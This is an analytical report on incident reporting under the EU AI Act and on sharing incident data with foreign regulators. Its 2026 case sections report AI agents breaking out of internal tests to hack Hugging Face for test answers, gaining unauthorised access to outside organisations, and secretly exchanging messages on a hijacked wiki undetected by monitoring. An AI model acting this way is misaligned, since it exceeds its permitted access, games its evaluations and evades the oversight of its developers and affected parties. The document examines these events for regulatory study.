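# Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act and the sharing of incident data with other countries

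## Article 73: reporting serious harm from high-risk AI systems

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission calls it "the first-ever legal framework on AI" in its *AI Act* overview. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It applies to any company or body that puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether that provider is based in the Union or in a third country (any state outside it), as the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. It also requires these providers to tell public authorities when their AI is involved in serious harm.

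The Act distinguishes AI systems, which it classifies by use, from general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that falls under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside check before sale. Providers of high-risk systems report under Article 73, while providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55.

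Supervision is divided in roughly the same way. National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems in their own member state, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 transferred some AI systems to the AI Office. It now has sole responsibility for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems of the first type, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the AI Office's wider role among eight changes that companies should prioritise.

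### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) a person's death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
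- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss is not a serious incident, because the harm must have happened. However, OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the definition as covering a system that "causes or may cause" such harm. Article 73 allows uncertainty only about whether the AI system caused the harm.

The words "directly or indirectly" matter because most high-risk systems advise a person who then acts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes a "but for" test, under which the system caused the harm if, without the malfunction, the harm would not or probably would not have occurred in the form it took. A system indirectly harms a patient if it misreads a scan and a doctor therefore chooses the wrong treatment. A credit-scoring system indirectly harms an applicant if it wrongly marks them as unreliable and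 the bank then refuses the loan. The Commission would exclude harm caused by a user's own unexpected error or by uses that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

Breaches of fundamental rights are the hardest of the four to define. The Act uses the word "serious" for the other three but not here, so on a literal reading a single act of discrimination would be reportable. In the draft, the European Commission wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. But the wording of point (c) does not support this threshold, and the draft gives no number for it. The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own example of the refused loan, which concerns one person.

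The draft is more concrete on the other harms. Being admitted to hospital, or having a hospital stay prolonged, can amount to serious harm to health. A disruption is irreversible if, for instance, the operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure or cannot restore essential records. To count as serious, damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price, though the amount is not the only factor.

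### From the harm to the Commission

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. Under the draft guidance, a provider that does not know where the incident occurred reports to the authority of the member state where the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has its place of business.

The deployer will often see the harm first. Article 26(5) then requires it to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

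The deadlines depend on the harm, as the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out:

| Type of serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| General rule | 15 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Widespread infringement (roughly, the same unlawful harm across several member states) | 2 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |

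These deadlines are outer limits. Under the general rule, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The outer limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so prolonging the investigation into the cause does not extend it.

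It is less clear whose awareness starts the reporting period. Article 73 refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", without explaining when the deployer's knowledge applies. The Commission's draft mentions only the provider in its main passage on deadlines. A cautious provider would count from the date when either of them first knew.

A provider that does not yet have the facts may file an incomplete report and complete it later. The Commission expects this when it is still unclear after two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must notify the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft counts software updates, overwritten training data and changed log files as possible alterations,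 so a provider may have to notify the authorities before patching a failure.

The market surveillance authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. Those bodies can ask for the documentation. Since July 2026, they have directed these requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documentation from the provider if necessary. The national authority must notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted.

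Providers of systems under the AI Office's sole supervision report to the AI Office instead, with the same deadlines. The AI Office then passes the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located. It can also fine these providers for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to them. Penalties for other providers depend on the rules that each member state sets.

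### Where other EU law already requires a report

Many operators of high-risk systems already report failures under other laws. Article 73(9) therefore limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights for providers of Annex III systems who are subject to equivalent rules. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices.

The draft guidance applies the first exception to three laws. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, operators of essential services report significant disruptions within 24 hours. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The Digital Operational Resilience Act covers banks and other financial firms. In these sectors, Article 73 then applies only to discrimination and similar harm. The European Commission gives the example of a system that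 uses a stand-in for household income to decide where to cut electricity during shortages, so that poor districts lose power first.

Under Article 73(9), the exemption depends on whether the *provider* is subject to equivalent reporting, but the Commission's draft exempts whole sectors and does not resolve the difference. A software firm that sells a control system to an electricity grid may have no reporting duty under NIS2 or the resilience directive. If its system wrecked a substation, the grid operator would tell the authorities responsible for those laws, and on the Commission's reading the firm would not have to report to the AI authority. Yet in the same draft the Commission tells providers to treat an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act. If whole sectors are exempt, the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure would apply to few incidents.

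Makers of lifts and toys with high-risk AI may have to report the same event twice, once under the AI Act and once under their product law. Article 73 does not apply to cars and aircraft. The draft still groups machinery with lifts and toys, but the 2026 amendments have since moved it to the group with cars and aircraft. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, including ones that reflect Article 73, to apply by 2 August 2028.

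### The guidance is still a draft

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice invited comments until 7 November, especially examples of overlap with other reporting regimes. The template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. According to DLA Piper (2025), it is meant to ensure that companies record and submit the correct minimum information.

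Much of the criticism concerns the Act's wording. DLA Piper describes "broad industry criticism" of vague or undefined terms in the definition, which make it hard for companies to build a reporting process. An academic article, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, finds the Act vaguer than OECD work on what makes an incident serious, and doubts that the threshold will be applied uniformly. The draft partly addresses this with examples for health, infrastructure and property. For fundamental rights, it mostly replaces one vague term with another, since two authorities could easily disagree about what "large scale" means for a mid-sized employer.

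The draft is also unfinished. Several lists end in an empty bracket, and the Commission twice puts off explaining how the AI Act fits with other reporting laws to "a later point". Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025, still listed the guidance as in preparation. There is no sign of a final version as of early December 2026, so providers can use the draft to prepare, but it may still change.

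### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for deciding what is high-risk, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

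Article 73 is in a different chapter and is not on the postponed list. Formally, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 73 appears to bind nobody yet. Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is among the postponed rules. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system reached the market before the new dates, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly from those dates onward. Every system on sale today is covered by that provision. This conclusion is an inference from reading the articles together, and the amending regulation does not state it, but official practice is consistent with it. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed to 2027 or 2028. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on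 a template for another high-risk duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment, which does not apply until 2 December 2027.

Article 111(2) will exempt some systems from Article 73 for much longer. The exemption applies to the type and model of a system, not to each copy. If a vendor lawfully puts one copy of a recruitment tool into use in November 2027, it can still sell the same tool to new customers in 2030 with no duty to report under Article 73, provided the design stays the same. Vendors update software all the time, so how long a system stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a "significant" change, and the amending regulation gives no test for this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

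### A recruitment tool that rejects one ethnic group

Suppose a company in Ireland launches a CV-screening tool in January 2028, built on a model licensed from another firm. Article 73 applies to the tool because of its launch date, and supervision stays with national authorities because the model comes from another firm.

On 1 March a French employer discovers that the tool has been rejecting qualified applicants of one ethnic origin. It informs the provider the next day. Such discrimination breaches EU equal-treatment law, and the Commission's draft lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity as a reportable case. Under the general 15-day deadline, the provider must report to the French market surveillance authority by 17 March, or by 16 March if the deadline runs from the employer's discovery. The French authority informs the national equality body, notifies the Commission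 at once and has seven days to take measures. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the rejected applicants.

On 9 March the provider's engineers trace the fault to a ranking component that all its customers use, including employers in Spain and Poland. No one there has complained, but the Act's definition of a widespread infringement includes likely harm, so the two-day deadline arguably starts with the engineers' finding. On that view the report is due on 11 March, before the original deadline.

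Suppose instead that the provider waits for complaints, and that a Spanish employer finds the same pattern on 20 March and a Polish one on 3 April. The definition has two parts. The first requires harm to people in at least two member states other than the state where the act originated or took place, or where the provider is located. The second requires the same operator to be causing similar harm in at least three member states at the same time. The Act puts neither "and" nor "or" between them. If the infringement is the Irish company's and began in Ireland, the first part is probably met after the Spanish finding. After the Polish finding both are met, and the provider has until 5 April at the latest to report.

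This assumes that the provider commits the infringement. If each employer is responsible for its own discrimination, there are three separate incidents and the 15-day deadline applies to each. The Commission's draft supports the first view, since it counts any act or omission causally related to the system. Its examples of the "collective interests" that a widespread infringement must harm are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions. The list omits equal treatment, although an interest shared by a whole ethnic group fits the draft's description.

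By April, the French, Spanish and Polish authorities, the Commission and the three equality bodies should each have a report. The Irish authority, which is closest to the company, receives no report from the provider unless the tool also caused harm in Ireland. If Italian employers use the same tool and no one has complained, the Italian authority would depend on the Commission for a warning. The draft guidance has only an unfinished line about an "Alert System" for such warnings.

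If the Irish company had built the underlying model itself, it would have sent its report to the AI Office. The AI Office would then have had to inform the Irish authority, but the new rule does not require it to tell the market surveillance authorities in France, Spain or Poland.

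## The duty for the most capable models and its first test in 2026

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". Unlike the duty in Article 73, this one already binds companies. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, a date that the 2026 amendments left unchanged (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

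The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety rules assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but they warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days and does not list what a report must contain. It also relies on Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident, which concerns AI systems, although a single model can underlie thousands of systems. The Code of Practice fills most of these gaps.

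### Commitment 9 of the Code

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter covers serious incidents. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories have to monitor their own models and also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report an incident to the provider or the AI Office. The Code's stated reason is that the evidence is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of the harm.

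The initial report covers:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved, and what material documents its involvement;
- what the provider has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do.

A root cause analysis can follow later. It describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The provider adds any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, although a near miss alone does not require a report under the Code either.

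The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Type of harm | Latest date for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage | 5 days after awareness |
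| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after awareness |

"Awareness" here means that the provider knows its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. A reasonably likely link between the model and the harm is enough, as under the general rule of Article 73. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define them.

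The provider must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which means repairing the harm where possible and assessing and reducing the related risks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Providers keep their records for at least five years.

Article 73 has no equivalent of the five-day deadline, and Article 3(49) does not include cybersecurity breaches among its four harms. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. On a strict reading, a breach is therefore a serious incident only if it also causes one of the four harms, such as serious damage to property. However, a signatory that follows the Code as written would report any serious breach.

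### Signatories and other providers

By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but no fixed number of days applies to them. The AI Office could use the Code's deadlines as a benchmark, but it would have to justify this in each case.

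In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for these models, with guidance on what to include. It is separate from the draft template for Article 73. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a principle also found in the Code. The law firm compares this to the reporting of data breaches under EU privacy law, but is not sure the principle will hold in practice. Ten months after the template was published, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* still described the Act as unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

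### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it. HSF Kramer (2026) report that the company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several service credentials, and had informed law enforcement. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. On 21 July OpenAI said that the attack came from AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that it had not released.

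Euractiv confirms that OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office, but the exact date is unclear. A reposted news story, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, cites a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 16 July, the Code's five-day deadline expired on 21 July, the day of the company's public statement. The deadline would have been earlier if the company knew sooner.

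The breach fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, but it fits the Act's definition of a serious incident less easily. Nobody was hurt and the known financial harm was limited, so meeting the Act's definition would depend on whether the intrusion seriously harmed Hugging Face's property or exposed personal data in violation of EU privacy law.

US law may not have required a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of incident those laws cover require actual injury or damage on a scale the breach did not reach. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena consider it far from clear that the breach met every part of that test.

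Days later, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Faegre Drinker. It found that Claude, its AI model, had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

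### Whether the Act covers models under test

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market. OpenAI's test was internal, and the company has said the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research model it never released. Anselm Küsters, a digital policy specialist at the think tank CEP, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. He adds that Article 55(1)(c) itself concerns models on the market.

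The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how the exemption would apply when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An accidental escape does not fit this definition well, since OpenAI had tried to keep its models off the internet. The Commission might do better to argue that breaking into another company is not a "testing" activity, even if it began during a test.

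Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, say that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible reason, which would also explain the "luck" in their title, is that one of the two models was already a commercial product. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, argues that the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol had to secure the model and report serious incidents because it was available in Europe. This argument would not apply to an escape involving only an unreleased model.

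Even for the Hugging Face breach, the argument has two weak points. First, GPT-5.6 Sol must have been on the European market before the test, because Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a model is placed on the market. Second, the released model must have contributed to the harm. The Code accepts indirect involvement, but if the unreleased model would have broken in alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail the "but for" test that the Commission has proposed for Article 73.

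OpenAI might also reply that the tested version was not the one it sold. Arnold and Llerena note that the researchers had switched off the safety filters that block high-risk hacking in the public product. The Code makes this reply difficult, because its definition of a model includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. Under the Code, signatories should also manage risks during development and both before and after release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2(8) exempts, so the AI Office may be unable to enforce this part of the Code for a model that has never been on the market.

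The answer matters because companies often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, and want reporting laws to cover models that are not public. MLex reports that EU lawmakers and legal experts are already debating whether to amend the Act for the same reason. If lawmakers don't amend it, two companies could suffer identical attacks, and only the one whose attack involved a released model would have to report it.

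### Incidents that caused little visible harm

OpenAI was much slower to disclose another incident. In spring 2026 its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack five days after Hugging Face itself had announced it, but the dormant wiki had no security team to raise the alarm.

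Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both articles appear to draw on the same Commission remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The confirmation is stronger evidence because it comes from a named official, but it doesn't establish whether the report was on time. If the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI would have missed it unless it reported well before going public, because its leaders had known about the incident for weeks by then.

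Probably no deadline applied. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the incident may not meet the Act's definition or count as a *serious* breach under the Code. It is not clearly a near miss either, because the agents took over someone else's website. Yet a regulator would presumably want to know that a company's agents had exchanged messages on an outside site for two months without its monitoring detecting it.

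A third case concerns RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, in part by trying to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which is plausible, but even a broad reading might not cover the RubyGems case if OpenAI's account is right.

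On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of its models acting unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. Such a framework can help reveal harmless but worrying incidents, although it does not change what the Act requires.

### From requests for information to planned investigations

When OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, the reporting duty was in force but the AI Office could not yet punish anyone for ignoring it. Since 2 August it has been able to demand information, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence that begins with a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers.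 A provider that ignores such a request, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, can be fined for that alone.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that, on security, the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

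OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October, which suggests a second round after the August letters.

In November, Uuk reports, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not believe the reports it had received gave a full count.

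On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc's summary of what Bloomberg's sources said, the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That charge would be separate from one of late or missing reports, because Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption.

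The AI Office has few people for this work. The Next Web reported that the enforcing unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. A year earlier, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They also urged the Commission to pay technical experts more and recruit them faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

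Numbers matter because the AI Office depends heavily on what providers tell it. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, which could reveal incidents that a provider misses or conceals. In November, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, sent an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they called for the capacity to check providers' claims independently, including their evaluation results and how much computing power they use.

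## What the EU may share abroad, and with whom it works

An AI model that fails in France is usually on sale in Canada and Japan too, so an incident report held by the AI Office could help other governments. The main rule on sharing such reports is Article 78 of the AI Act, which makes them confidential but lets authorities share them with foreign regulators under certain conditions.

### The duty of confidentiality

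Article 78 binds the Commission, the market surveillance authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. Under the text in the EU AI Act's *Article 78*, they must protect in particular:

- intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code;
- the Act's effective implementation, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
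- classified information.

The confidentiality duty covers reports about both high-risk systems and the most capable models, since Article 55(3) applies Article 78 to any information the providers of those models hand over. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Confidentiality probably also makes reports more candid, because companies would write as little as possible if they expected rivals to read their root cause analyses.

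Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk or use their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. An authority therefore can't keep every report indefinitely in case a foreign partner asks for it.

### The opening for third countries

Article 78(5) allows confidential information to leave the EU on these conditions:

- the sender is the Commission or a member state;
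- the recipient is a regulatory authority of a third country;
- the exchange is necessary, and consistent with international and trade agreements;
- a confidentiality arrangement with that country is already in place, either bilateral or multilateral, and guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

The article permits sharing but does not require it, so no foreign government can use it to demand a report. It does not favour or exclude any country. The United States, Britain and China, for example, would all have to meet the same conditions. In practice the main test would be whether the arrangement is "adequate", which the Act does not define. The Commission would have to judge whether a foreign regulator could comply with the arrangement, and would presumably consider the country's laws and record.

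The word "regulatory" could exclude some of the EU's closest partners. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models but often have no power to regulate them. *Looking ahead*, a 2025 paper on cooperation between the AI Office and Britain's institute, describes the office as a regulator and the institute as a body that handles companies' proprietary information. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has a nearly identical clause, but the text on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman uses the wider term "relevant authorities". It is therefore doubtful whether the AI Office could send a confidential report to the British institute, even if officials on both sides had signed an arrangement.

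Article 78(3) may require the Commission to consult a national authority before disclosing information that the authority gave it in confidence. The wording is unclear, and this duty could apply to all such information or only where police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use the AI system and disclosure would endanger security. On either reading, the national authority cannot veto disclosure, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act requires its agreement.

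### Other limits on a transfer

An incident report may contain personal data, such as the health data of a patient whose scan was misread. The AI Act leaves EU data-protection law in force, so even with a confidentiality arrangement, sending this data abroad needs its own legal basis, such as a Commission decision that the receiving country protects personal data adequately. The Commission has made such a decision for Britain but not for China. Authorities can often avoid the problem by removing names and other identifying details, although the facts of a rare case may still reveal who the patient is.

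Trade secrets and security-sensitive details are harder to remove because they are often the most useful part of the report. A root cause analysis, for example, could help a foreign regulator check whether other models have the same weakness, but it could also help an attacker repeat the incident.

The Commission is also reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 78 protects investigations, so the Commission would have good reason to hold back those companies' reports for now.

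The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Authorities therefore receive no incident reports about these systems under the Act, so the EU has none to share.

### What can travel without an arrangement

Article 78 protects the information in a report, but authorities can still draw general findings from it. The likely position for each kind of information is:

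| Information | Can it go abroad without a confidentiality arrangement? |
|---|---|
| A provider's full incident report | No |
| The same report without personal data | No, if it still contains trade secrets or other protected information |
| Statistics that identify no provider | Probably yes |
| A warning about a dangerous system | Yes, if another rule allows the authority to issue it |
| Facts that the provider has published | Yes |

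The entry on warnings is based on Article 78(4), which does not affect existing rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". Article 78(4) creates no new power, so an authority that wants to warn a foreign regulator needs a power from another provision.

Statistics are least likely to identify a company when many companies contribute to them. That should be the case for high-risk systems, but the safety rules for the most capable models may apply to only a handful of providers. If the AI Office announced that it had received one report of a serious cybersecurity breach in July 2026, readers could probably work out which provider had filed it. The Office could use broader categories or publish only once a year, but the figures would then be of little use as a warning.

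Suppose British employers also use the Irish company's recruitment tool that rejected applicants of one ethnic origin. Without an arrangement, the French authority could not forward the company's report to a British regulator, though it could pass on anything already public. The company could send the report to the regulator, because Article 78 does not stop a provider from disclosing its own secrets. This may be the quickest lawful route for now, but it depends on the company choosing to share the report.

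### No public sign of a confidentiality arrangement

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the EU has concluded any confidentiality arrangement under Article 78(5), though an unpublished one may exist. If none does, the EU is barred from sending confidential incident reports to the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, as well as to China.

The nearest thing is an administrative arrangement with Singapore, which the European Commission announced on 20 November 2024 in *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety*. It covers sharing information and best practice on the safety of general-purpose models, along with joint testing, benchmarks, standards and research. The announcement mentions neither incident reports nor confidentiality. According to MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, the Singaporean side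 includes a regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and a university centre that serves as the country's AI safety institute. Adding incident reports would require a guarantee of confidentiality, and the reports would probably have to go only to the regulator.

Still, an agreement under Article 78(5) may not need to be a treaty. The Commission's services and a Singaporean ministry signed the Singapore arrangement, and officials could perhaps conclude a confidentiality arrangement in the same way.

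There is no sign of even a general arrangement with Britain. *Looking ahead* recommended consistent channels for risk monitoring and incident reporting between the AI Office and the British institute, partly because their mandates and definitions differ. It also advised each side to work separately where confidentiality or sensitivity requires it. Both recommendations could apply to a full incident report, so the proposed channels would work best for sharing definitions, trends and public facts.

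### Where the EU already cooperates

According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the AI Office promotes the EU's approach to AI, works with similar institutions around the world, and supports the development and implementation of international agreements. It has more than 125 staff in six units. None of the units is devoted to foreign relations, but the Office has an adviser for international affairs. The AI Board, which brings together member state representatives, also advises on international partnerships. The published list of tasks does not include exchanging incident reports with other countries.

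**The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science** links government bodies that test advanced AI. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the AI Office took part in its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The agenda included the risks of AI-generated content. In July 2025 the AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity part of a joint test of AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Members exchange test methods and results through the network, but there is no public evidence that they exchange incident reports.

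This work is still relevant to incidents. Without anyone disclosing a confidential report, a shared test of hacking ability could show that several models can do what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. The test would not show what went wrong inside a particular company.

**The G7 Hiroshima process** began in 2023, when Japan chaired the group. The EU takes part in the G7 alongside the seven member countries. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct that encourages developers of advanced AI to share information about incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire based on the code. These answers come from the companies, not regulators, and describe how each company manages risks and incidents in general rather than individual cases.

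**The OECD's incident work** is closest to the subject of Articles 55 and 73. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects cases from news reports, and its common reporting framework sets out which facts an incident record should contain. The European Commission said in its notice on the draft guidance for Article 73 that it was seeking alignment with both. Alignment concerns definitions and formats. If the EU and Japan recorded the same facts about each incident, they could compare statistics without exchanging reports. There is no sign that EU authorities feed confidential reports into the monitor.

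The OECD also separately defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The EU's reporting duties have no such category, so even a perfectly aligned EU database would lack most near misses unless companies reported them voluntarily.

### The Call for Control

After the summer's incidents, several governments asked for more than common definitions. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, with others, published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It refers to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification. They also call on governments and regional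 organisations to strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents".

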